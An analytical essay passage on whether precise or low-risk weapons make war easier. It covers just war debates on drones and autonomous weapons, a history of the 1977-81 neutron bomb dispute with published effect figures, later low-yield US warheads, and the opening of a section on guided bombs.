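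Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, objects to the idea that force can be "too easy". In *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, Anderson (2011) argues that a critic who says this must have some notion of the right amount of force. Less harm to civilians is better, all else being equal, which gives a rough measure for the conduct of war. The decision to go to war has no such measure, because a victory for one side is a loss for the other and the two sides disagree about whose cause is just. Anderson recalls a law student who told him that drones had pushed the disincentive to use force below its "efficient level". Another student, shaking with anger, asked how he could treat the danger to soldiers as something to adjust.

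Anderson's argument works against anyone who wants to keep war difficult so as to reach an ideal amount of it, but most critics don't need such an ideal. They can believe that easy force leads to more unjust attacks without knowing how much war there should be, just as someone can believe that a court convicts too many innocent people without knowing how many convictions there should be. Anderson also concedes that a government deciding whether its cause is just may consider how tempted it is by easy force, which is close to what Cortright is asking for.

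If making force harder to use deters unjust attacks, it also deters just ones. In *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War*, Dunlap (2016), a retired Air Force major general, worries about just attacks being deterred. He was writing about the Obama administration's requirement of "near certainty" that a drone strike would kill no civilians, which was stricter than the law. He points out that an official who blocks a strike gets no blame for the people the surviving terrorist goes on to kill. He uses the film *Eye in the Sky* as an illustration. In it, British and American officials delay a strike on men preparing a suicide bombing because a girl is selling bread inside the blast zone.

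A sufficiently precise weapon would remove the officials' dilemma, since they could stop the bombers and spare the girl. It would do the same for a government that could halt a massacre only by attacking gunmen in a crowded town. In such cases, precision lowers the threshold for using force, and the result is good. The Libyan example is slightly different, because intervention there depended on low risk to the intervening forces.

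In practice, it is hard to tell when caution has gone too far. Walzer recounts that after the attack on the USS Cole in 2000, the CIA located a bin Laden camp in Afghanistan. Surveillance photographs showed children's swings outside some of the huts, and the United States did not attack. Walzer presents this as an example of proper care. Dunlap would presumably want officials to also count the people bin Laden might later kill, and al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 in September 2001. But nobody could have known that number in advance, and killing bin Laden might not have stopped the plot. A rule that let officials kill children based on such guesses would permit many strikes that prevented no attacks.

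### Weighing the gain against the loss

Even if every added strike is unjustified, the gain from more humane conduct could be larger than the harm those strikes do. In the earlier example, the new weapon saved 800 lives in the strikes that would have happened anyway. If 100 added strikes killed 400 people, the weapon would have saved 400 lives overall.

A critic might reply that killing 400 people in attacks that should never have happened is worse than causing the same number of deaths in a justified campaign, so one total can't simply be subtracted from the other. Moyn would add that deaths are the wrong thing to count. In the Guardian essay he describes the "most elemental face" of the new American wars as control through domination and surveillance. A foreign power could keep a population under permanent threat while hardly ever killing anyone by mistake.

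Anderson, on the other side, doubts that the number of times a state uses force is a good measure of how much force it uses, because a series of small operations might replace a large war. They might also provoke one, and he treats this as an empirical question that philosophy can't answer. If small strikes usually prevent large wars, the easier-wars argument fails by its own standard, however many strikes there are.

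### Force short of war

An added strike may fail the standards for starting a war but meet a looser one. In a preface to his *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer distinguished "actual warfare", such as a ground invasion, from lesser measures such as no-fly zones and pinpoint missile strikes. Brunstetter and Braun build on this distinction in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*. They propose separate principles for limited force, which they call *jus ad vim*, because they think the principles for resorting to war fit small operations badly.

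Under the requirement of last resort, a state may go to war only after reasonable alternatives have failed, because war is so destructive and hard to control. Destroying a single weapons store risks much less, and doing it early might avert a war. Brunstetter and Braun would therefore allow limited force in some cases where war would be wrong, but they want a state to consider how likely its strike is to escalate.

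Helen Frowe, a philosopher, replies in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that the new principles are unnecessary and that the case for them rests on an implausible reading of the old ones. The proportionality test, for instance, already weighs the harm of an action against the good it should do, so a small strike has less harm to justify than an invasion. If Frowe is right, critics and defenders of drones can argue about a strike under the same rules.

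A more permissive category of force could also itself lower the threshold for using it. Christian Enemark asks in *Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force* whether drone strikes are acts of war, law enforcement or force short of war. The answer matters most when strikes go on for years, because each of several hundred strikes might pass as limited force even though together they would look very much like a war.

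### Killing without risk

Another objection, made by Kaempf in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, is that a side loses its justification for killing enemy soldiers if it can do so without any risk of dying. Those soldiers may be conscripts who have wronged nobody, so it is not obvious why killing them isn't murder. Kaempf's answer is that soldiers on each side put those on the other in danger, and so each kills in self-defense. His clearest case of killing without risk is the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which the United States had no combat deaths.

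Kaempf accepts that perfectly equal risk has hardly ever existed and that every army tries to make itself safer than its enemy. His claim is about extreme inequality across a whole war, but it is hard to say where ordinary advantage ends. Wittes and Singh describe the history of weapons, from the thrown spear to the drone, as a search for ways to strike from farther away. Anderson observes that a naval officer who fires a missile from a ship is about as remote from the target as a drone pilot, yet nobody complains about the officer. This suggests that many people who object to drones are objecting to something other than remoteness, though it doesn't show that either the officer or the pilot is justified.

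A more serious difficulty for Kaempf is that soldiers also defend other people. Suppose a drone crew kills militiamen who are about to massacre a village. The crew is in no danger, but the villagers are, and hardly anyone would think better of the strike if the crew first exposed itself to enemy fire. Mutual risk may explain why soldiers on both sides of an ordinary war are permitted to kill each other, but it doesn't seem to be the only thing that can justify killing.

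Mégret draws a more limited conclusion from the operator's safety. He argues that the laws of war tolerate some civilian deaths because soldiers would otherwise have to run greater risks to avoid them, and that this reason is much weaker when the attackers are already perfectly safe. On this view, a state with drones may still use force, but it should accept fewer civilian deaths than a state whose pilots are in danger. Anderson mentions a practical reason to think it could. A team on the ground may feel pressure to strike in poor conditions because it might not get another chance, whereas a drone crew can usually wait.

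### Machines without fear or anger

In a 2010 article, which Cortright mentions in a footnote, the roboticist Ronald Arkin extended the case for safe attackers to autonomous weapons, arguing that they might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers who are frightened or angry, or who have just lost a friend, sometimes shoot people they should have spared. A machine has no such feelings, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until it has properly identified a target, even if it is destroyed while waiting. Arkin did not expect such machines to be perfect, and nobody had yet built one. They would also lack pity, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing when the law permits it.

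The philosopher Peter Asaro had already raised the opposite concern in 2008. He argued that a democratic leader who wants support for a war has to persuade citizens that not too many of them will die. Robots make that easier, and so make it easier to lead an unwilling country into war. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey similarly thinks that body bags coming home restrain leaders much more than deaths on the other side do.

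Arkin and Asaro could both be right, because Arkin is talking about how robots would fight and Asaro about whether leaders would send them. Robots might follow every rule of conduct in a war that should never have started. Both arguments rely on robots being expendable. A commander can risk losing a robot while it confirms its target, and a president can send robots abroad without risking soldiers' lives.

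In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) set aside the question of conduct by assuming that autonomous weapons will cause no more civilian casualties than conventional forces. They consider this assumption optimistic, but even so they expect more wars. A strong state that attacks a weak one would face less opposition at home because fewer of its soldiers would die. The weaker state, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two powerful states might be more willing to start small clashes, some of which could escalate. These risks would increase as the technology improves, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

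These are predictions, and the paper offers little direct evidence that autonomous weapons have had such effects. The claim about small clashes also conflicts with Lin-Greenberg's view that a state has less reason to retaliate when it loses only a machine.

Soldiers can also restrain a government by refusing to take part. Walzer considers the argument that a president who asks nothing of citizens has less need of their consent, and he recalls the ancient claim that poor Athenians deserved a share in government because they rowed the warships. He replies that Congress could supervise drone warfare if it had the will, and that winning a war will require soldiers for the foreseeable future. The second point gets weaker as machines take over more of the fighting. Remote control alone doesn't remove many of the people who might object, since by Walzer's account it takes some 170 people to maintain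 drones and get them into the air, but autonomy could eventually remove far more.

### Is this an objection within just war theory?

Critics often say that autonomous weapons would undermine two principles governing the resort to war, proportionality and last resort. The philosophers Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo think this version of the objection is too imprecise to succeed. Proportionality in the resort to war, unlike proportionality in attack, compares the destruction of an entire war with the good the war should achieve. The critics claim that autonomous weapons would make the destruction look smaller and so tip the comparison towards fighting.

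Blanchard and Taddeo reply that precision is a property of a weapon, whereas proportionality is a judgment about a particular war, its purposes and all of its bad effects. Those effects might include an affront to human dignity if machines decide whom to kill. The objection also requires a forecast about a long series of future wars, and there is no rule for how the severity of one affects the next. Finally, they answer the fear that states will rush to war by asking "rush to what?", because they argue that new weapons change what war is, so wars before and after autonomous weapons may not be comparable.

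The principle of last resort doesn't support the critics either. It requires a government to consider alternatives seriously before it fights, whatever the war would cost. A leader who skips the alternatives because robots are cheap breaks the principle, as would a leader who skipped them before sending infantry. Whether leaders will behave this way is a question about their conduct, and Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that the feared wars may happen. They don't conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable.

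They are right that a temptation to break a rule is not a flaw in the rule. But the temptation can be a good reason to restrict the weapon, just as a society may restrict a drug because people are likely to misuse it. The objection then becomes an argument for regulation, which needs evidence about how governments behave. It also has to allow that if a weapon really makes a war less destructive, some wars that would have been disproportionate become permissible, so not all of the added force is an abuse.

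### Precision, safety or autonomy

The critics are objecting to operator safety, which autonomy extends by taking more people out of danger. Two older weapons help to show this. A commando's rifle is very discriminating, but using it is dangerous. The German V-2 rocket of the Second World War was wildly inaccurate, and its crews fired it from hundreds of kilometers away. Asaro's argument about casualties at home, Kaempf's argument about mutual risk, and the British study's explanation of the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen all apply to the V-2 and hardly at all to the rifle.

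Tolstoy worried that people accept war more readily when it is less cruel, so his concern applies to the rifle. Kaag and Kreps's worry about careless choice of targets also concerns accuracy, though the attacker's safety probably adds to it. Autonomy raises a separate problem only where it removes people who might have refused an order, or leaves the choice of a particular victim to software.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, which would restore some of the risk to soldiers without making any weapon less accurate. It would also endanger soldiers partly to restrain politicians, even in justified wars. Cortright insists that he doesn't object to keeping troops safe, but the restraint he thinks would have prevented the strikes in Pakistan was largely the danger to American commandos. Less accurate drones would not have restored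 that danger, and they would have killed more bystanders in any strikes that still went ahead.

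## The neutron bomb dispute, 1977 to 1981

The neutron bomb comes closer than drones do to separating the safety of bystanders from the safety of the attacker. The US Army planned to fit it to short-range missiles and artillery that already carried nuclear warheads in Europe, so American gunners would have run much the same risks as before, but there would have been less damage around the target. Opponents argued that a president would be more willing to use a weapon that did less damage, which was a nuclear version of the easier-wars argument.

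### How the weapon works

A fission weapon, such as the Hiroshima bomb, gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. Biddle (1981), in *Neutron Bomb*, wrote that about 85% of that energy becomes blast and heat and only 5% becomes prompt radiation, which is released at the moment of explosion. A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion makes hydrogen atoms fuse and release many fast neutrons. In many hydrogen bombs, a jacket of uranium-238 absorbs these neutrons and adds to the blast. According to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the neutron bomb leaves out this jacket and lets the neutrons escape. They can pass through tank armor and kill the crew.

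A neutron bomb needs a fission trigger, and about 65% of its energy goes into blast and heat. Writers at the time often repeated that it released 80% of its energy as radiation, but Biddle gave that figure for a hypothetical weapon powered by fusion alone.

The weapon also has to be small, because the reach of the blast grows faster than that of the radiation as the explosion gets larger. The lethal radiation extends well beyond the blast only at about one kiloton or less, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Neutron Bomb Is Not a Death Ray* (2024). One kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT, about 90 times the yield of the MOAB, one of the largest conventional bombs.

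In 1978, Samuel Cohen, the physicist who invented the weapon, published estimates of its reach, which the Heritage Foundation reprinted that year in *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense*. The table gives some of his figures in feet from the point directly below the explosion. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. Vardamis explained in *The Neutron Warhead* that 8,000 rads disables a person within minutes and kills in a day or two, while someone at the edge of the lethal area may live for several weeks. The Army's casualty scale started at 650 rads. A blast of 4 pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure badly damages ordinary houses.

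| Burst height | Warhead | 8,000 rads | 650 rads | 4 psi blast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1-kiloton neutron | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 500 ft | 1-kiloton fission | 1,300 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 500 ft | 10-kiloton fission | 2,500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,500 ft | 1-kiloton neutron | 2,500 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 1,500 ft | 10-kiloton fission | 2,500 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 ft | 1-kiloton neutron | 1,000 | 3,500 | 0 |
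| 3,000 ft | 10-kiloton fission | 1,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

At 500 feet, the neutron warhead delivers the same radiation as a fission warhead ten times as powerful, but wrecks houses across only about a fifth of the area. According to similar figures from EBSCO, either weapon would disable tank crews across 1.5 square kilometers, but the fission warhead would damage buildings across nearly 5 square kilometers, compared with 1 square kilometer for the neutron warhead.

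The damage to buildings would depend heavily on the height at which the Army exploded the weapon. At 1,500 feet, the weapon would keep its full range against tank crews and do much less damage to buildings. At 3,000 feet, the blast pressure on the ground would stay below 4 psi, but the area receiving 8,000 rads would shrink to about a sixth of its size, so the Army would need roughly six times as many warheads to disable the same tanks at once. Biddle reported that Cohen wanted to explode the weapon at about 3,000 feet, while Pentagon fact sheets suggested 100 feet, a height at which it would significantly damage most nearby buildings.

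### Soviet tanks on German soil

NATO's planners worried about a sudden attack by massed Soviet tanks. The Heritage Foundation counted 20,500 Warsaw Pact main battle tanks in Central Europe and 7,000 NATO tanks. It reported that the latest Soviet tank, the T-72, could withstand blast pressure of up to 65 psi, so a fission warhead had to be large or land very close to stop one.

NATO would also have fired these warheads at its own territory. West Germany averaged more than 650 people per square mile. In a 1955 war game called Carte Blanche, NATO commanders assumed that 335 nuclear weapons would explode within two days, 268 of them in West Germany. They estimated 1.5 million immediate German deaths and 3.5 million wounded. (Vardamis gives 355 weapons over three days.) Helmut Schmidt, later the West German chancellor, wrote in 1962 that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons "will not defend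 Europe, but destroy it".

Soviet leaders might therefore have doubted that NATO would ever carry out its threat. Cohen's invention was meant to make the threat more believable. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), he liked to say that he worked out the idea in 1958 in 15 or 20 minutes with a slide rule. The United States successfully tested a device in 1962, but the Pentagon showed little interest in using it on the battlefield until the 1970s.

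The weapon's promoters considered it humane. David Jones, an American diplomat at NATO in the late 1970s, called it "a very humane exercise on our part" in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. Cohen was more guarded. He thought using any weapon was immoral, and argued that the differences between ways of killing mattered much less than the obscenity of war itself. He reasoned that if nuclear war was the worst obscenity, adopting the means to deter it was a moral duty.

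### From a budget line to a stockpile

On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post published a front-page story by Walter Pincus under the headline "Neutron Killer Warhead Buried in ERDA Budget". ERDA was the agency that developed American nuclear weapons. President Jimmy Carter, in office for less than five months, had not known that its budget included money for the warhead.

The Senate debated the weapon in closed session on 1 July and voted 43 to 42 against Mark Hatfield's amendment to cut its funding. John Heinz, who supported the amendment, told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Neutron Bomb* that he was reserving judgment on the weapon and objected mainly to starting production before any committee had held hearings. In September the House rejected a ban on funds by a wider margin, 297 to 109, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 562* (1977).

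Opposition was stronger in Europe. Egon Bahr, a leading figure in Schmidt's own Social Democratic Party, called the weapon a symbol of the perversion of thought. In the Netherlands, a campaign against it drew 50,000 demonstrators and 1.2 million signatures, according to Gizmodo. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned NATO governments by letter in January 1978 not to accept it, and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to outlaw it.

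NATO governments were often more favorable to the neutron bomb in private than in public. In July 1977 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that NATO officials wanted the weapon but were "terrified by the political consequences" of seeming to approve of nuclear war on their own soil. Carter wanted the Europeans to agree to take the weapon before he ordered production, but they wanted him to order it first. Schmidt also insisted that West Germany not be the only country to accept it.

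By March 1978, diplomats had arranged a compromise. The United States would announce production and offer not to deploy the weapon if the Soviet Union made concessions, perhaps by withdrawing tanks or limiting its new SS-20 missiles. If the Soviets refused, NATO would deploy it. Carter then cancelled the meeting where NATO was going to announce the plan. Schmidt complained afterwards that he had threatened to resign in order to win support for the plan at home.

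On 7 April 1978, President Carter deferred production of enhanced radiation weapons and said that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. He also ordered new warheads that could be fitted with the neutron components later (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

Accounts of Carter's reasons differ. William Woessner, another American diplomat, repeated a story that Carter had prayed one night and woken up convinced that the weapon was immoral. Others said Carter believed that the Germans were about to back out. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, uses declassified documents to dispute both explanations. He argues that Carter doubted the weapon's military value and feared that a limited nuclear war would escalate. Carter wrote to Brzezinski in August 1978 that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans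 committed to accepting it, and production of the components quietly went ahead. In March 1980 he told a visiting German politician that "we are still building the neutron bomb". Carter would probably not have done this if he had thought the weapon uniquely immoral, so Viola seems to me to have the better case on that question. Carter's offer to deploy it is harder to reconcile with the idea that he thought it useless.

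In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan ordered full production without asking the allies for a commitment and kept the weapons in the United States. A partly released directive from that year restricts the stockpile to American territory, though censors removed the name of the weapon (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The first President Bush withdrew American battlefield nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The United States dismantled its last neutron artillery shell in 2003, and nobody had ever fired one in war.

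### Better deterrence or likelier use?

Fred Wickner, a Pentagon consultant, argued for the weapon on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in July 1977. He said that to deter an attack, NATO had to convince the Soviets that its weapons would stop their army and that NATO would use them. Its European members, he argued, would never agree to use weapons that destroyed everything around them.

Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, called this a contradiction. He didn't see how the United States could make its threat more credible without becoming more likely to use the weapon. Hatfield told reporters that because the weapon was more precise, there was "more temptation to use it", which could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

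There is no contradiction, because the threat could become more credible while the event that would trigger it became less likely. The chance of nuclear war by this route is the chance of a Soviet attack multiplied by the chance that NATO would respond with nuclear weapons. Suppose these are 2% and 50%, which gives 1%. If the neutron bomb raises the chance of a nuclear response to 80%, it reduces the overall risk only if the chance of an attack falls below 1.25%. Nobody knew the real numbers. Vardamis, an Army officer who was fairly sympathetic to the weapon, doubted that it would deter the Soviets much more than existing warheads did. Deterrence also does little to prevent a war that begins by accident or misunderstanding, and in such a war a greater readiness to use nuclear weapons only adds risk.

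Supporters also replied that the weapon would not lower the nuclear threshold at all. General Niles Fulwyler, who was in charge of the Army's nuclear policy, told Biddle that the decision to use any nuclear weapon first would be terrible for any president and that "that terrible moment will not be easier" with a neutron bomb. This may well be true, but if the decision remained just as hard, the Soviets had no new reason to expect a nuclear response, and much of the argument from credibility disappears. Supporters could still argue that the weapon would stop more tanks once a president had decided to use it, and that this alone might discourage an attack.

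Scoville doubted even that, saying that troops with a lethal dose might keep fighting for up to two hours. John Lehman, a former arms control official, answered that crews who took half an hour to die would not be very effective in the meantime. The two men were partly talking about different doses, since a crew near the explosion would collapse quickly and one farther away would not. Vardamis imagined that doomed soldiers at the edge of the lethal area would be well enough to fight and would probably want revenge.

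The Soviets could also spread out their tanks. Biddle thought NATO would then need more warheads and would destroy a larger area. The Heritage Foundation welcomed this because scattered tanks would be easier targets for conventional guided weapons. Scoville replied that NATO's existing nuclear weapons already forced the Soviets to spread out. Biddle and Vardamis both warned that the Soviets might attack the warheads before NATO could fire them, which is the kind of incentive to strike first that Fearon thought could narrow the range of possible settlements.

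The most important disagreement was about whether a nuclear war would stay limited. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, thought the odds were high that both sides would lose control and fight an all-out nuclear war, however carefully they chose the first targets. The humane case for the neutron bomb depended on avoiding that escalation, because in an all-out war most people in the villages spared by the first few warheads would probably die soon afterwards.

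### Which people, and which property?

Newspapers described the neutron bomb as a weapon that killed people and spared property, and critics called it the perfect capitalist weapon. Jones recalled the American retort that it was the perfect communist weapon, since it would kill capitalists and preserve the means of production.

The slogan was wrong about property. Fulwyler said that a distant observer could not tell a neutron bomb's explosion from that of a standard fission weapon. Even by Cohen's figures, a neutron bomb exploding at 500 feet would wreck houses more than a third of a mile away in every direction. It would spare property only in that it would destroy less than a larger warhead. The planners' main purpose was to kill tank crews with less harm to the Germans around them, not to save buildings.

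It is harder to say whether the neutron bomb would have harmed fewer Germans, because the answer depends on the weapon it is compared with. It would give people outdoors the same dose of radiation, out to the same distance, as a 10-kiloton fission warhead exploding at 500 feet. Someone standing in a field half a mile from the targeted column of tanks would die in either case. But the fission warhead's larger blast and fireball would also injure people farther away, and the blast might bring down solid cellars on some people sheltering closer in. The neutron bomb would also produce less fallout.

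The neutron bomb would probably kill more civilians than a fission warhead of the same size. In Cohen's table, the 650-rad circle has a radius of 4,000 feet for the neutron bomb and 2,500 feet for the fission warhead, so its area is about two and a half times as large, while the blast damage is only slightly smaller. Robert McCloskey, a former American ambassador to the Netherlands, may have had this in mind when he said that the weapon would do less damage to buildings but might cause more civilian casualties, and defied anyone to present that as a virtue.

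Sources disagree about which of these comparisons is right. The Heritage Foundation put the yields of the warheads in Central Europe at 10 to 50 kilotons. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the Lance missile and eight-inch howitzer warheads that the neutron bomb was going to replace as one-kiloton weapons. The older Lance warhead had several settings, from about half a kiloton to about fifty. The neutron bomb would have spared many people if commanders would otherwise have chosen the high settings to stop tanks, but it might have spared nobody if they would have chosen the low ones out of concern for the Germans.

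The number of warheads also matters. Computer war games at the Livermore weapons laboratory suggested that NATO would need 10 to 40 fission warheads to defeat a Soviet armored division, or about half as many neutron warheads. At West Germany's average density, nearly 1,200 people lived within 4,000 feet of any point. Five to twenty neutron warheads would therefore put roughly 6,000 to 23,000 people inside the 650-rad circles, if the circles didn't overlap and nobody had fled or taken shelter. Officials' estimates for a whole war ranged from "well under 100" warheads to "hundreds". J. Carson Mark, who had led the design of nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, thought that knocking out even three tanks with one warhead would be a good result.

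All of this assumes that NATO would have used nuclear weapons anyway. If NATO would otherwise have held back, every civilian the neutron bomb killed would have been an additional death, except any who would have died in a longer conventional war. The break-even calculation doesn't help, because no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The Cato Institute paper, published in 1982, accepted that the neutron bomb seemed the most desirable nuclear warhead, but argued that NATO could instead stop tanks with conventional guided munitions, which carried no risk of fallout and much less risk of starting a nuclear war. The paper quoted William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research under Carter, who had told Congress in 1978 that guided artillery shells would soon make the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks "the wrong thing". A research group had counted 49 types of antitank weapon that NATO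 already had or was developing.

Fulwyler replied to such arguments that NATO could never have enough guided weapons to counter the attack he expected. Biddle noted that many analysts disagreed with Fulwyler. No Soviet attack ever tested either view, but the proposal to use guided weapons seriously challenged the humane case for the neutron bomb. If guided munitions could counter the attack, the neutron bomb was the more destructive option, however well it compared with older nuclear weapons.

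### Why people were outraged

Americans at first leaned toward building the weapon, by 44% to 37% in polls from August 1977, two months after the Post's story. By 1978 opposition had risen to about 47%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. In Britain, 72% of voters who had heard of the weapon opposed its deployment. Congress shifted less than the public. Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 984* (1978) records that in May 1978 the House voted 306 to 90 against taking away the president's discretion to produce it. In 1982, the Cato Institute paper described informed Americans as about evenly divided.

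These figures don't show why people objected, but press coverage explains much of the timing. Newspapers and magazines had described the weapon in 1959, and Congress had debated it openly in the early 1960s. The Army put neutron warheads on its Sprint antimissile system in 1975 with no comparable outcry. Harold Brown thought that without Pincus's articles, the Army would have deployed the weapon in Europe and "nobody would have noticed".

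The wording of the coverage probably mattered too. The New York Times called the weapon "a virtual death ray". Vardamis pointed out that the Pentagon could just as truthfully have called its "enhanced radiation" weapon a "reduced blast" warhead. In *The Neutron Bomb*, Aquino (1980) found that officials seemed to have either not known or ignored the weapon's properties when making major decisions, and concluded that its image had become the real issue.

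That image drew on a horror of radiation, which can kill slowly and painfully. Critics compared the weapon to poison gas, and the comparison had some basis, since international law bans poison even against soldiers. But small fission warheads also kill largely by radiation, and NATO had kept them in Europe for years. Scoville, who opposed both, described the neutron bomb as a "mini-nuke dressed up in slightly gaudier clothes". So people may have been horrified by an existing danger that they had only just learned about from the press.

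The Soviet Union tried to encourage the outrage. InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* describes a CIA study from September 1977 of a campaign that used front organizations and every kind of media. The campaign could spread an argument that many people were already prepared to believe, but it is unlikely to have created the opposition. American newspapers had published the main charge before the campaign was well under way, and the number of signatures on the Dutch petition equaled about one-twelfth of the country's population.

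Quarrels within NATO explain why Schmidt and Carter behaved as they did and why the affair did so much diplomatic damage, but not why people joined demonstrations.

I think the underlying cause in Europe was fear of a nuclear war there. Jones recalled that the Germans disliked nuclear weapons that looked usable, especially in their own neighborhood. In 1979 NATO agreed to deploy new Pershing II and cruise missiles, which had much longer ranges and which nobody promoted as sparing civilians, and these also provoked huge protests. This suggests that Europeans would have opposed almost any conspicuous new nuclear weapon on their soil, whether or not its makers called it humane. The claim that the neutron bomb would spare civilians did not remove that fear, and may have increased it by making the bomb seem easier to use.

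### Smaller warheads since the Cold War

The argument returned after the Cold War. In 1993 Congress prohibited research and development that could lead to a new American nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. Supporters of the ban feared that such weapons would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. The second Bush administration wanted more freedom to study low-yield weapons, partly because an enemy might not believe that the United States would use its large warheads against a small state. Congress repealed the research ban in 2003 but kept a rule that it must specifically authorize the development of any new low-yield weapon.

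The United States has since made some of its weapons less destructive without building another neutron bomb, partly by improving their accuracy. The distance at which blast destroys a given target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb that lands twice as close needs only about an eighth of the yield. The B61-12, an air-dropped bomb with a guided tail kit, applies this principle. Its reported yield settings run from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, and it replaces older bombs, some with much higher maximum yields. General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 2015 that lower yield and less fallout could make such a bomb seem more usable to some presidents.

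The W76-2, a submarine missile warhead, has a lower yield but does not make the missile more accurate. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018, mainly because it feared that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a losing war and expect the United States to back down rather than reply with a large one. The administration argued that a smaller American warhead would correct that expectation and so raise the threshold for nuclear use. FCNL (2018), a Quaker lobbying group, quoted critics who feared that a president "might feel less restrained" about using the warhead in a crisis. Wickner and Scoville would have known both arguments from the neutron bomb dispute.

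The W76-2 also raised a problem that the neutron bomb did not, because it travels on the same missile as far larger warheads and Russia could not tell from the launch which kind was coming. The Senate also argued over whether Congress should keep its power to authorize new low-yield weapons, and three Republicans joined the Democrats in trying to preserve that power. The Navy deployed the W76-2 in late 2019, and the Biden administration kept it after a review in 2022.

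The United States has not made lower yield a general rule. It finished producing the B61-12 at the end of 2024 and then began making the B61-13, which has the same guided tail but a much higher maximum yield, for use against harder and larger targets. In Russia, the neutron bomb, which the Soviet Union had condemned, began to look useful. According to a CIA report from 2000 described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Russia had inherited a warhead of about a third of a kiloton from Soviet tests that simulated the neutron bomb. Like NATO in the 1970s, Russia now lacked the stronger conventional army and feared having to fight on its own soil.

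### A weapon nobody used

Nobody has used a neutron weapon in war in the forty years since the dispute, but this is weak evidence for either side. Supporters can say that the weapon helped deter an attack, and opponents can say that protest and Carter's deferral kept it out of Europe, where it might have been used. However, nobody used the larger fission warheads either, and the Soviet Union may never have intended to attack. The case therefore can't show whether reducing the harm from each use makes a weapon more likely to be used.

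The dispute is better evidence about approval. In this case, the promise of sparing civilians did not win over much of the public, and opponents treated that promise as a reason for alarm. The cause of the hostility cannot be isolated, because the weapon was nuclear, killed by radiation, had a frightening name, and would probably have been used in populated areas whose residents had not agreed to host it. Researchers have since used survey experiments to vary some of these features separately. A guided conventional bomb has none of the first three, so the public's hostility to the neutron bomb gives little reason to expect the same response to precision in general.

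## Guided bombs and missiles from Vietnam to the present

Unlike the neutron bomb, guided bombs have been used in war for more than fifty years. Governments have used the extra accuracy both to spare people near a target and to hit targets they would once have left alone.

### How guidance works

A crew that releases an unguided bomb half a second late can miss by hundreds of feet, and nobody can correct the bomb's path as it falls. *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) describes the American solution, a kit that bolts onto an ordinary bomb. One aircraft shines a laser at the target, which reflects the light upward in a widening cone. A second aircraft drops its bomb into the cone, where a seeker in the bomb's nose detects the light and moves the fins to steer toward the target. A typical bomb missed by 420 feet at the start of the Vietnam War, while bombs with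 the better of two versions of the kit missed by about 20 feet when the Air Force tried them in combat in 1968.

Laser guidance fails when cloud or smoke hides the target. The JDAM, which the United States first used in combat during the 1999 Kosovo war, uses satellite signals to steer to coordinates loaded by the crew. It works at night and in any weather, and the crew does not need to see the target. It is usually somewhat less accurate than a laser-guided bomb, and if the coordinates are wrong, it hits the wrong building even when it works properly, as happened at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

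The Thanh Hoa bridge, on a main supply route through North Vietnam, is the standard example of what guidance achieved. By 1972 the United States had flown 871 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft without knocking it out. On 13 May 1972, F-4s attacked it with 26 laser-guided bombs and knocked its western span off the abutment. Air University, an Air Force school, instead credits nine bombs in April. Greater explosive power also helped, since some of the 1972 bombs weighed 3,000 pounds, while the first raids had used 750-pound bombs and light missiles. But the gain from accuracy was still enormous. Markham and Schmitt estimate that in the Second World War, 1,500 aircraft had to drop about 9,000 bombs to have a good chance of destroying one small target.

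After the 1991 Gulf War, Congress's auditors disputed the claim by the Pentagon and its contractors that a laser-guided weapon could destroy one target with one bomb. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the coalition used an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones on each target it destroyed. The F-117 stealth aircraft hit with 41% to 60% of its bombs, compared with the 80% that the Air Force had reported.

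### Guided weapons and civilian deaths

Fewer than 1% of American munitions in Vietnam were guided. That share rose steeply in later wars, but civilian deaths did not fall steadily.

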